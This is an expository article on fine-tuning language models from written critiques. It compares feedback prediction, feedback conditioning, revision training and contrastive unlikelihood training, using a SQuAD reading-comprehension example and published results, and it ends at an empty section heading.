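# Training Language Models to Predict Written Feedback: Methods and Evidence

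## Scalar labels, written critiques and supervised fine-tuning

Feedback prediction trains a language model on written criticism. The model answers a question, an annotator writes an assessment of the answer, and further training raises the probability that the model assigns to that assessment. *LaFFi* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to reading-comprehension questions and got more accurate answers than training on the correct answers did. Most further training uses either example answers or numbers such as ratings and rewards. Feedback prediction uses the ordinary training method for language models, with the written assessment as the target.

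### Next-token training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The model generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities and appending it to the text.

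Training uses the same probabilities. At each position, the training text supplies the true next token, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

If the text continues with "all the fish", the textbook's model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" and then 0.77 to "the". We will assume it gives 0.50 to "fish". With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.821, 0.261 and 0.693, which add up to 1.775 and average 0.592. The sum is also the negative logarithm of 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50, the probability of the whole phrase, so lowering the loss is the same as making the phrase more probable. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss. If an adjustment raised the probability of "all" from 0.44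 to 0.60 without changing the others, the average would drop to 0.488. Throughout, the model receives the true preceding tokens as input, even where it would have predicted different ones.

Pretraining applies this procedure to enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues it, with the same loss, on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a target text that the model should produce. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, that it is called "supervised" because every prompt in the data comes with a correct answer or a suitable response. Plain SFT, with an answer as the target, is the usual case and the natural baseline for feedback prediction.

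The example used throughout comes from Li and colleagues. In the passage, Forbes reported in November that Beyoncé was the top-earning woman in music for the second year in a row, with $115 million. The question is who reported this, and the correct answer is "Forbes". Plain SFT would use the passage and the question as the prompt and "Forbes" as the target. Now suppose a model answers "Billboard", which is plausible in a story about music but does not appear in the passage.

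### Rewards and reinforcement learning

A scalar label is a single number, or a yes-or-no mark, attached to an answer. It is called a reward when training tries to maximise it. A program can compute the label by comparing the answer with a known solution, or a rater can assign it on a scale such as 0 to 4. It can also come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method gives each answer a score z and models the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second as 1/(1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead for the first answer gives 0.88. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices, and the network can then score answers that nobody has judged.

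In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the gradient is that of the cross-entropy loss used in SFT, with each generated response weighted by its reward. If the wrong answer "Billboard" gets a reward of 0, its weight is 0, and in this simplest version it has no effect on the model. Practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, commonly the average reward over several attempts at the same question. "Billboard" then gets a negative weight whenever another attempt succeeds, and becomes less probable. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this weakness at length.

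### Four labels for one wrong answer

An annotator who sees the answer "Billboard" could record any of the following.

| Label | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Score | 0 |
| Correct answer | Forbes |
| Preference | "A magazine" is a better answer than "Billboard" |
| Critique | "Incorrect. The passage attributes the report to Forbes and never mentions Billboard. The correct answer is Forbes." |

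The score rules out one answer but doesn't show which other answer is correct. Song and colleagues put the content of such a label at "a single bit of information" per attempt. That is an upper limit, which a yes-or-no mark reaches only when success and failure are equally likely. For a model that fails 95 times in 100, one more 0 carries about 0.07 bits. The correct answer settles the question completely but doesn't explain what was wrong with "Billboard", and plain SFT doesn't use the model's own attempt at all. A preference ranks two answers without showing whether either is good, and in this example neither names Forbes.

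The critique follows the format Li and colleagues set for their annotators: the correct answer, a verdict on the model's answer and a reason. A reader can recover the 0 and the word "Forbes" from the critique, but can't reconstruct the critique from the 0. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training and prompting with verbal feedback, arranges training methods by how much they compress feedback, from full critiques to preference labels. Compression discards the location of the error and the reason for it, so critiques may carry more usable information. This depends on what the critique contains, since one consisting only of the word "Incorrect" gives no more information than a 0.

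Costs are harder to rank. To collect extra answers for their reading-comprehension dataset, *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid $9 an hour and recommended a pace of five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds and 6 cents an answer. Preferences between longer responses cost more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair, and a range of 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Preferences are still attractive because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, a person can prefer one response to another without knowing how to produce either, while writing good responses from scratch is slow and expensive.

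Two studies differ on how much time explanations add to a judgment. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. A categorical judgment took them 56 to 57 seconds on average, and explaining it aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, about five times as long. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) found a much smaller difference: annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two responses and 455 seconds, 9 per cent longer, when they also marked particular passages. Marking a passage is less work than explaining a judgment in full, and these annotators had to read a difficult query and two long responses before choosing, so most of their effort went into reading. An explanation adds relatively little work when the judgment is already laborious, but when the judgment takes a few seconds, as with "Billboard",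 writing the explanation would be most of the work.

Song and colleagues claim that text feedback is generally richer than a scalar reward and takes less work to produce than a full demonstration. The second part is plausible for a long mathematical solution or a short story, where a demonstration may run to pages and a useful criticism to two sentences. It is false for the Beyoncé question, because the demonstration is a single word that the dataset already contains, while the critique is nearly twenty words long. In reading comprehension, critiques are therefore worth the extra work only if they produce better results from the same number of examples.

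### Two losses and a puzzle

Let x stand for the question together with its passage, y for the model's answer and c for the critique of that answer. Let a be the correct answer, and write P(a | x) for the probability that the model assigns to a given x. The two training losses are then:

- Plain SFT: −log P(a | x)
- Feedback prediction: −log P(c | x, y)

Each is a sum over tokens, exactly as in the calculation for "all the fish". In the running example the first is the loss on "Forbes" when the input is the passage and the question. The second is the loss on the whole critique, from "Incorrect" to the final "Forbes", when the input also contains "Billboard". The wrong answer enters the second loss purely as input. Song and colleagues, who use the same loss alongside reinforcement learning, treat y as a constant, so that the gradient comes from the critique's tokens alone. (Other methods make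 the critique part of the input, or train on an answer that someone has rewritten in the light of it.)

The model is trained to predict critiques, but people will ask it for answers. Answering means producing y given x, and the feedback-prediction loss does not include P(y | x). No term in that loss directly makes "Billboard" less likely as an answer to the question, or "Forbes" more likely. The word "Forbes" does occur in the critique, but there the model predicts it as part of a critique, after seeing a wrong answer. In principle, a model could become an excellent critic of other answers and still answer "Billboard" itself.

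If answers still improve, the improvement must come through the weights that the two tasks share. Song and colleagues write that the benefit of their version "is not obvious a priori", and they offer a theoretical analysis to explain it. In Li and colleagues' version, the critique also contains the correct answer, so some of the benefit may come from that answer rather than from the criticism.

### Measuring the answers

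The apparent size of an improvement depends on the measure, and measures in this field can give very different results. Li and colleagues tested on the development set of SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) built in *Know What You Don't Know* by adding questions whose answers are not in the passage. The correct response to those questions is to abstain. They make up 5,945 of the 11,873 questions in the development set, so a system that always abstained would be right 50.1 per cent of the time.

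Suppose two models are given ten questions, five of which are answerable. Model A abstains on all five unanswerable questions and three of the answerable ones, and gets one of the remaining two right. Model B never abstains and gets four of the five answerable questions right. Accuracy is the share of all ten questions on which a model responds correctly, counting abstention on an unanswerable question as correct. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the answerable questions that it answers correctly. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), an average that is closer to the lower of the two.

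| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6/10 = 60% | 1/2 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% | 29% |
| Model B | 4/10 = 40% | 4/10 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% | 53% |

Model A has higher accuracy than Model B but a much lower F1 score. A training method that turned A into B would therefore look like a failure if judged by accuracy and a success if judged by F1.

The name F1 can also mislead, because the official SQuAD score computes it separately for each question, from the words the model's answer shares with the reference answer, and then averages over the questions. For example, if the reference is "Forbes", the answer "Forbes magazine" has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, while the stricter exact-match score gives it 0. In SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang report that always abstaining therefore earns an F1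 of 48.9 on the test set. Under the table's method, always abstaining would have a recall of 0.

Li and colleagues print no formula for their F1, but it seems to be closer to the kind in the table than to the official one. Before fine-tuning, their model mostly replied that the answer could not be found, and they report a precision of 19.23 and a recall of 8.53 on a scale of 100, which combine to an F1 of about 11.8. The official rule would have given a model that abstained so often a score near 50. Their F1 should therefore not be compared with published SQuAD scores.

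## Choosing how to use a critique: predict it, condition on it, or train on the revision

An attempt at the Beyoncé question gives developers three texts: the passage with its question (x), the answer "Billboard" (y) and the critique (c). They can train the model to predict the critique, or put the critique in the input and train the model to produce the answer. They can also have the answer rewritten using the critique and train on the revision, y′. All three methods use next-token cross-entropy loss and differ only in which texts are the input and which is the target.

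| | Feedback prediction | Feedback conditioning | Revision training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Passage, question, "Billboard" | Passage, question, critique | Passage, question |
| Target | The critique | "Billboard" | "Forbes" |
| Loss | −log P(c ∣ x, y) | −log P(y ∣ x, c) | −log P(y′ ∣ x) |
| Needed for training | Answers and critiques | Answers and critiques, some of them favourable | Answers, critiques, and a way to write and check revisions |
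| Input at test time | Passage, question | Passage, question, a favourable critique | Passage, question |

Conditioning uses the wrong answer, "Billboard", as the training target, but the model learns to produce it only when given a critique that calls it incorrect. At test time, the developer supplies a favourable critique instead.

Revision training adds nothing when a dataset already contains short correct answers. In the running example, the revision is "Forbes", so the training pair is identical to the one in plain SFT and doesn't include the critique. Researchers developed revision training for summaries and computer programs, where good answers are long and many are possible.

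### Revision training

The best-known version is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which grew out of Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. One round has five steps:

1. The model answers a question or carries out a task.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A language model receives the task, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
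4. A scoring procedure or a test selects a good revision.
5. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that revision given the task alone.

ILF uses critiques only to produce better training targets. Mathematically, the ideal training set would contain answers in proportion to an exponential function of their quality. Sampling from that distribution directly is impossible, so ILF samples critique-guided revisions, which should be closer to it than the model's first attempts, and keeps the best one for each task. It then fine-tunes the model on the selected revisions with ordinary supervised learning.

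In the 2022 study, the researchers themselves critiqued summaries of 100 Reddit posts. InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote 20 revisions of each summary. The researchers kept the revision whose embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, was most similar to the critique's, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these revisions. On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51 per cent of the time. For a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries, the figure was 44 per cent. The standard error on each figure is 5 points, so the results are promising but inconclusive.

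Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, repeated the experiment with hired annotators and up to 5,000 critiques, each about the most important shortcoming of a summary. Similarity to the critique no longer picked out good revisions: evaluators preferred its choices to random ones only 48 per cent of the time. The researchers instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the critique, in five different wordings, and kept the one with the highest average probability of "Yes". This beat random choice 56 per cent of the time. (Simply taking the longest revision managed 65 per cent.)

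After training on 5,000 revisions, GPT-3's summaries beat human ones 31.3 per cent of the time. The human summaries were much better than those used in 2022, so the lower win rate does not show that the method had got worse. Annotators had written them for the study, and evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' summaries 72 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries gave 28.9 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the safe conclusion is that revisions were about as good to train on as summaries written by people. The researchers reached parity with the human summaries, at 50.8 per cent, by generating 64 summaries of each post with the fine-tuned model and using a reward model to select one.

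Most of the improvement from revising came from the instruction to try again rather than from the critique. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original summary 59.4 per cent of the time when the model revised without a critique, and 63.9 per cent when it had one. Selecting among five revisions raised the figure to 69.1 per cent. The critique mattered more for the specific fault that the annotator had found, which revisions fixed 31 per cent of the time without the critique and 50 per cent with it.

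The evidence from programming is stronger, because tests can show whether a program works. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) used MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks, and CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model generated 30 programs for each task, and on 321 tasks all 30 failed. For each of these tasks, annotators chose a failed program that looked easy to repair, wrote a critique and made the smallest repair that passed the tests. A critique and repair together took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average.

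Given a critique and one worked example, CodeGen-Mono wrote revisions that passed the tests only 2 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore trained a separate copy as a reviser, using the annotators' repairs for 44 tasks, and the rate on other tasks rose to 19 per cent. The reviser made 30 attempts at each of 128 further tasks and solved 61 per cent of them at least once, which gave 78 working programs. The original model then trained on those programs, with only the task descriptions as input.

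The table gives the results on 100 test tasks. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that one generated program passes all of a task's tests, and pass@10 is the estimated chance that at least one of ten does.

| Programs used for fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by annotators | 33% | 68% |
| Reviser's programs, from annotators' critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
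| InstructGPT's programs, from its own critiques, two worked examples | 25% | 59% |

The headline gain, from 22 to 36 per cent, is measured against training on reference solutions for the same tasks, which made the model's first attempts slightly worse. The gain over the untrained model is 10 points, which is still large for 78 training examples. The 3-point lead over the annotators' own repairs is weak evidence of a real difference, since the test had only 100 tasks.

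Chen and colleagues suspect that the reference solutions worked badly as training data because their style was unfamiliar to the model. CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability to more of the reference solutions than of the revisions, so learning from the revisions should have required smaller changes to the weights. The 2023 summarisation study supports only half of this explanation. GPT-3 assigned higher probability to the revisions than to the human summaries, but training on the revisions moved the model further from its starting point. This surprised Scheurer and colleagues.

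A control experiment shows that the critiques contained usable information. When the researchers paired each program with a critique of a different program, the share of tasks the untrained model repaired within ten attempts fell from 13.8 to 4.0 per cent.

The need for a capable reviser was a serious obstacle in 2022. In a simple test that required deleting specified offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time with 175 billion parameters and about 9 per cent with 6.7 billion. This is much less of an obstacle now, and Chen and colleagues already note that prompting an off-the-shelf model is often enough. However, failed revisions still contribute nothing to training. Song and colleagues, whose self-distillation method adds rewards to this kind of training, found that keeping only the successful revisions worked less well than methods that also learn from the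 failures.

### Why asking for praise can change the answer

Feedback conditioning needs no reviser, but it depends on the model responding sensibly to a critique of an answer that it has not yet written. The reason it might do so is Bayes' rule. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, call a model trained in this way a feedback-conditional policy. With enough data, it should approach

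P(y | x, c) ∝ P(y | x) × P(c | x, y).

The first factor is the original model's probability of giving the answer, and the second is the probability that the answer would receive that critique. Suppose the critique is "Correct." and the numbers for the Beyoncé question are as follows.

| Answer | Original probability | Chance of receiving "Correct." | Product | Probability given "Correct." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
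| Billboard | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| Forbes | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.90 |
| A magazine | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

The last column is each product divided by 0.317, the sum of the products. The probability of "Forbes" rises from 0.30 to 0.90, although "Correct" contains no information about magazines. Luo and colleagues show that the same distribution solves a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the log-probability of a favourable critique and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

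Feedback prediction trains the second factor in the formula. Luo and colleagues use terms from robotics to relate prediction to conditioning. Predicting the critique from the answer is like a forward model, which predicts the outcome of an action, and conditioning on the critique is like an inverse model, which finds the action that leads to a desired outcome.

The table assumes a model that has learned the relation perfectly. A real model never calculates the second factor. It has to learn from examples what praised answers have in common, then identify which answer would be praised for a new passage. If the original model gives "Forbes" zero probability, conditioning cannot produce it. Conditioning on praise also has no effect if the trained model's answers don't depend on the critique.

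The request at test time must be general, like "Correct.", and the training data must include similarly general critiques. The critique in the running example contains the correct answer, and an equally detailed favourable critique would have to contain it too, so nobody could write one for a new question without already knowing the answer.

### Chain of Hindsight and the feedback-conditional policy

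Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put two answers and their feedback into one sequence. For the running example, the sequence might read "Bad: Billboard. Good: Forbes." The model trains only on the answers, not the feedback words. The bad answer comes first, so the model conditions on it when producing the good one. At test time the prompt ends with "Good:". Because the two answers are often alike, the model could learn to copy the earlier one, so the researchers randomly hide up to 5 per cent of the preceding tokens during training.

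Chain of Hindsight trained models on three collections of human preferences, covering summaries, dialogue and answers to questions. For summaries, 75 evaluators preferred its output to that of reinforcement learning from human feedback 45.3 per cent of the time, preferred the latter 30.8 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Against a simpler form of conditioning, with one label and one answer in each example, they preferred Chain of Hindsight 42.3 per cent of the time and the simpler method 29.6 per cent. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with plain supervised fine-tuning.

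This is only weak evidence about critiques, however, because the feedback came from templates such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", which the researchers filled in from ratings. When they compared the full method with a version that used binary feedback, evaluators preferred the fuller wording 15.1 per cent of the time and the binary version 10.6 per cent, and called the other 74.3 per cent ties. Most of the benefit came from showing the model labelled good and bad answers.

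Luo and colleagues used real critiques written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. In the offline stage, Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction training, wrote eight solutions to each of a large set of mathematics problems. The researchers kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions and selected one right and one wrong solution to each. GPT-5-nano then critiqued every solution, and the researchers trained Qwen to produce the solution given the problem and the critique.

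The online stage repeats a loop. The researchers draw a favourable critique from a pool and place it before a problem, and the model writes new solutions. GPT-5-nano then critiques these solutions, and the model trains on each one paired with its new critique. If the model was conditioned on "correct and clear" but wrote a wrong solution, the new critique describes the error, and the model learns to associate that solution with criticism instead of praise.

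| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Conditioning, offline stage | 28.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 38.4% |
| Conditioning, offline and online stages | 38.7% |

The offline stage alone helped little, and less than training only on the correct solutions. After the online stage, conditioning performed as well as GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues' claim to learn without verifiers, scalar conversion or data filtering is true of the loss but not of the whole procedure. They used knowledge of which solutions were correct to choose the training problems, and numerical scores from GPT-5-nano to decide which critiques belonged in the favourable pool.

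The offline model had learned to respond to critiques. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it got 68.5 per cent right when the prompt contained a favourable critique and 17.1 per cent when it contained a hostile one. Without any of this training, the score was 63.8 per cent. Relative to that baseline, the hostile critique lowered accuracy by 47 points, while the favourable one raised it by only 5, because answering correctly still requires the ability to solve the problem.

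Conditioning can also fail in a way that the formula does not predict. When the pool contained critiques that praised concise solutions, the model wrote shorter solutions, received more praise for concision and trained on the result. Its solutions kept getting shorter, and training became unstable. After Luo and colleagues removed the critiques that mentioned length, the solutions grew longer again.

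The largest test of the idea uses whole documents instead of a model's answers. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade training documents and write a one- or two-sentence critique of each, then placed the grade or the critique in front of the document. They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, with grades on the mathematics and code in its training data. Its average benchmark score was 48.7, against 43.1 for ordinary pretraining. In other runs, critiques did 2.6 points better on average than other forms of feedback. The advantage almost vanished when the researchers didn't put a favourable prefix in front of the prompt at test time, so the improvement depends on asking the model for high-quality text. During supervised fine-tuning the gains were only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues' explanation is that developers have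 usually selected fine-tuning examples carefully, so there is less difference in quality to learn from.

### Contrastive training

Much of the training in conditioning still goes toward making wrong answers probable, even if only in the right context. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reasons to Reject?* that this makes bad answers more likely in other contexts too. Their alternative, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), uses the critique to find the faulty words and lowers the probability of only those words.

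Suppose the model's answer had been "The report came from Billboard." CUT calculates the probability of each token in that sentence twice, once with the real critique in the input and once with a fake favourable one. "The report came from" is about equally probable both times. "Billboard" might have a probability of 0.50 with the real critique, which says that Billboard is wrong, and 0.20 with the fake one. CUT flags a token when

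P(token | real critique) > λ × P(token | fake critique),

where λ is 1.1 or 1.2. Since 0.50 is more than 1.1 × 0.20 = 0.22, it flags "Billboard".

The unflagged tokens receive the ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the token's probability without any critique. The flagged token receives an unlikelihood loss, −w log(1 − p), with a weight w that grows with the token's probability under the real critique. If w is 1, lowering p from 0.60 to 0.20 cuts the loss from 0.92 to 0.22. The penalty makes "Billboard" less probable but doesn't specifically promote "Forbes".

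CUT adds a loss term that penalizes the faulty tokens in flawed answers. Satisfactory answers get the plain SFT loss, and flawed ones also get the conditioning loss, with the critique in the input. Training did not converge when the researchers penalized every token of a flawed answer, so finding the faulty ones is essential. Critiques that mostly praise are of little use here because they don't identify which words are wrong. For one experiment, Xu and colleagues had to use GPT-4 to rewrite an existing set of critiques that focused on strengths.

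### The three choices on the same data

Xu and colleagues also compared all three ways of using critiques on the same examples. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base model, which had only been pretrained, and the chat model of the same size, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. One dataset had 1,317 critiques of answers to general instructions, and the other had 10,827 examples from a summarisation task. They scored the instruction task by the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and the summaries by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text.

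| Training | Instructions, base | Instructions, chat | Summaries, base | Summaries, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 81.1 | 10.9 | 23.4 |
| Prediction, answer also a target | 7.1 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Conditioning | 10.2 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Revision training | 4.0 | 79.3 | 25.4 | 34.7 |
| CUT | 61.1 | 90.7 | 39.9 | 40.1 |

CUT is ahead in every column. Among the other three, prediction does best on summaries, and revision training is the only one that leaves the chat model's ability to follow instructions more or less intact. But the table is a poor guide to feedback prediction in the sense used here. Xu and colleagues' version, which they call forward prediction, trains the model to write the answer as well as the critique. Its loss is

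−log P(y | x) − log P(c | x, y),

with each term averaged over its tokens. In the running example, the first term would teach the model to answer "Billboard".

This was especially damaging in the instruction data, which contained no satisfactory answers. The model trained on 1,317 flawed answers as if they were good, and the chat model's score fell from 81.1 to 33.2. The extra term may have helped with summaries, though, by showing the model what a summary in this dataset looks like. Without that term, the loss would be the same as the one Li and colleagues used in LaFFi, but Xu and colleagues did not test that version.

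The other two methods were also at a disadvantage. The instruction data contained no satisfactory answers, so a model trained by conditioning never saw praise paired with a good answer, and requesting praise at test time would have given it little guidance. Revision training required the model to revise its own training answers, which the base model did badly. The method worked much better when it started from the chat model, which reached 83.2 when the researchers used each revision and its original as a preference pair instead of training on the revision alone.

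One ablation helps to explain CUT's lead. Removing the part of the loss that contains the penalty lowered the chat model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 52.6 to 39.0, the same score to two decimal places as conditioning obtained. The flawed answers became useful for training once the loss penalized their faulty words.

Luo and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of prediction with conditioning, using the same GPT-5-nano critiques for both. For prediction, they used Critique Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method that trains a model to write critiques of given solutions. Average accuracy in mathematics fell from the base model's 27.0 per cent to 9.1, while offline conditioning reached 28.8. The critiques probably caused the drop. A typical one described a solution as accurate, clear and concise, with a correct conclusion. That is informative enough as a label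 on a full solution, but a model trained to write only the critique gets no practice in writing mathematics. Practice in writing such short verdicts may also have weakened the model's tendency to work through a problem.

### What should decide the choice

When good revisions are available, training on them is hard to beat. A revision shows the model directly what it should do, the trained model needs no special prompt at test time, and in programming, tests can filter out bad revisions before training. This advantage shrinks when revisions are harder to check. For example, a language model used to select summaries did only a little better than chance. The advantage disappears for questions like the one about Beyoncé, where the revision is the answer already in the dataset, so training on it is just plain SFT. To get more from the critique in such cases, a developer has to train the model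 to predict it or condition on it.

The choice between predicting critiques and conditioning on them should depend mostly on the quality of the critiques. Conditioning can work with vague ones. When Luo and colleagues used critiques in the style of casual users, such as "That looks right to me", accuracy after both stages was 32.8 per cent, compared with 35.3 per cent for a professional reviewer's style under the same settings. Prediction trains the model to write the critiques, so they need to include evidence and reasoning. Mistakes in that reasoning are also a greater risk than with conditioning, because the model learns to reproduce them word for word. An advantage of prediction is that the model can learn from any number of wrong answers without being trained to give them.

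When an application has real feedback at test time, such as error messages from a compiler or replies from a user, it makes sense to train the model to improve an earlier attempt given a critique of it. This differs from the conditioning described above. In the terms of *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a feedback-conditional policy treats feedback as a goal, whereas here feedback is part of the situation to which the model responds. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained to act on critiques may also follow wrong ones. The skill also transfers poorly to first attempts. When Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts, the second attempts improved but the first barely did.

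Most users want the first answer to be right, before any critique of it exists. Revision training and feedback prediction both suit that case without any change to the prompt. Conditioning suits it only if a general request for praise works across all users' questions. The developer has to find the wording of that request by experiment.

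## Preparing the data and running the fine-tuning: the LaFFi procedure and its results

LaFFi is feedback prediction in its simplest form. Li and colleagues had a pretrained model answer 932 reading-comprehension questions, collected a critique of each answer, and fine-tuned the model to predict the critiques. They then tested the fine-tuned model on new questions.

Researchers had trained models to predict feedback on their answers before LaFFi, although Li and colleagues believed they were the first to make a language model do this directly. In 2016, researchers trained question-answering models to predict a teacher's written response, which they called forward prediction, and Xu and colleagues included a method of that name in their 2023 comparison. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 summarisation study by Saunders and colleagues that included critique prediction in its training data, but they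 object that the study needed large models and massive amounts of human data, and is hard to replicate. LaFFi's contribution is a version small enough for other groups to run. Others were working at a similar scale. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* describes fine-tuning a 40-billion-parameter model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, on about 1,000 records of written feedback.

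### The questions

The questions come from SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write its 53,775 unanswerable questions. Each question had to mention something in its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For the Beyoncé passage, a worker might have asked "Who reported that Rihanna was the top-earning woman in music?", for which the plausible wrong answer is "Forbes". When people or computer systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, their answer exactly matched the plausible one about half the time.

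The dataset has some errors. Of 100 unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues checked by hand, 7 had an answer in the paragraph. On the development set, crowdworkers, judged by their majority answer, matched a reference answer exactly or correctly abstained 86.3 per cent of the time. The best system tested in 2018 scored 65.1 per cent.

Unanswerable questions make up half of the development set but only a third of the training set (43,498 of 130,319). Li and colleagues drew their 932 questions at random from the training set, so about 311 of them should be unanswerable. If a model learned its abstention rate from this sample, it would abstain too rarely on the test.

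### Collecting answers and critiques

In LaFFi, the model that will be fine-tuned answers the questions first, so the critiques address mistakes it really makes. But those mistakes may be repetitive. Before fine-tuning, the model mostly replied that the answer could not be found, so many of the critiques probably corrected the same failure to find an answer that was there. Another model's answers might contain a wider range of errors, and developers could reuse the critiques to train several models, but some critiques would then address mistakes that the model being trained would never make. A model's mistakes also change as it learns, and LaFFi collects critiques only once, so it cannot address new errors that appear during training.

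LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, then drafted feedback on each answer. For the human version of the dataset, Li and colleagues divided the answers at random among six annotators, about 155 each. The annotators saw the passage, the question, the model's answer, the correct answer and the draft. They often had to correct the draft, but they could also accept it unchanged. The "human" critiques are therefore partly machine text that annotators edited or approved. Starting from a draft saves time, but annotators may overlook faults in it that they would have avoided in their own writing.

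Other researchers have asked annotators for slightly different feedback from LaFFi's correct answer, verdict and reason. In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues collected a correction, an explanation and the type of error for questions that require several steps of reasoning. The error type would be useful for the Beyoncé question too, because answering "Billboard", which does not appear in the passage, is a different error from picking the wrong name out of it. In programming, a computer can supply much of this information. In *LETI*, Wang, Peng and colleagues used error messages as textual feedback on code, alongside a label for whether the code was correct. Reading comprehension has no equivalent of an error message, so a person or another model has to write the reason.

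The most important choice is whether the critique should state the correct answer. If it does, every record contains the information plain SFT would have used. Including the answer takes no extra work when, as in LaFFi, the annotators can already see it. A critique without the answer might read "Incorrect. The passage never mentions Billboard." An annotator could write that without knowing who did report the story, which would help in tasks where faults are easier to spot than to fix. Leaving out the answer would also separate the effect of the criticism from that of the answer.

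### One training record

A record for the Beyoncé question might look like this. The wording is illustrative, but the parts and their order follow Li and colleagues' description.

| Part | Text | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Predict the feedback that the answer below will receive. | No |
| Passage | Forbes reported in November that Beyoncé, with $115 million, was again the top-earning woman in music. | No |
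| Question | Who reported that Beyoncé was the top-earning woman in music? | No |
| Model's answer | Billboard | No |
| Correct answer | The correct answer is Forbes. | Yes |
| Verdict | The predicted answer is incorrect. | Yes |
| Reason | The passage attributes the report to Forbes and never mentions Billboard. | Yes |

The model reads all seven parts, but the loss covers only its predictions of the last three. Leaving the input out of the loss is common practice in fine-tuning. It is essential here because a loss over the whole record would also teach the model to answer "Billboard", as Xu and colleagues' version of the method did. A small mistake in the code that selects the target tokens could therefore train the model on its own errors.

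The order of the parts also affects what the model has to learn. When the correct answer comes first, the model must find "Forbes" using the passage and the question, much as in plain SFT, except that the instruction differs and the input includes "Billboard". The verdict is then easy, because the model can compare the two names. If the verdict came first, the model would have to check "Billboard" against the passage before generating the correct answer.

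The answer also gets less weight than it would in plain SFT. The target in the table has 21 words, and only one of them, "Forbes", states the answer. If training averages the loss over tokens, as it often does, most of the signal comes from the rest of the critique. Some of that text is nearly identical in every record and quickly becomes easy to predict.

### Low-rank adaptation

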